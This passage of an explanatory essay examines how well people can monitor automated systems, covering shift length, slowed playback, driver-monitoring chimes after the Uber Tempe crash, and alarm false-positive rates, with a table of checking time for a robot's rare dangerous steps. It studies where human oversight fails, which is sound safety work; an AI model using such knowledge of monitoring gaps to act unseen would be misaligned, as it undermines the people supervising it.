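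**Short shifts** help counter the decline in attention over time. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes missed far fewer signals, and their reactions slowed much less. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, but Mackworth saw attention decline after half an hour. The Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, so the new limits alone would not have prevented the crash.

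**Slower playback** gives people more time to react, which is why Saunders and Sastry slowed down their Atari games. But it also means people have to watch for longer, and its effect on attention depends on the task. In a 1995 analysis that Klein and Feltmate summarise, people who had to compare each sight or sound with a remembered one lost about half as much sensitivity at slow rates as at fast ones. When everything they needed was in front of them at once, they lost slightly more at slow rates, though few experiments had tested this. Extra time also does little to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slower responses among the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried without success. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

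**Monitoring the watcher** can show when they look away. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars had a system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. If such a chime had sounded three seconds into the Tempe operator's last look down, she would have had about one second left to start braking in time. Warnings during her earlier looks down might have helped more, because she had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the previous three minutes. A camera can't show whether someone who faces the road is thinking about it. In laboratory searches, filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

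**Alarms** let people stop watching between calls, but when danger is rare, even an accurate alarm is usually false. Suppose a robot takes a million steps, of which 100 are dangerous, and its alarm detects 99 of them. If a person needs 25 seconds to check each alarm, the labour depends almost entirely on how often safe steps set it off:

| Safe steps that set off the alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours to check them all |
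|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 7.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 1.4 |

At ten steps a second, watching the whole run live would take 28 hours, so the first alarm creates more work than it saves. Only one in a hundred of its alerts is real, so checking them is another search for rare targets. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes computer security analysts with the same problem, who sift through large numbers of mostly false alerts. A less sensitive alarm reduces this work but misses more dangers, and a person who relies on the alarm is no longer looking for them.
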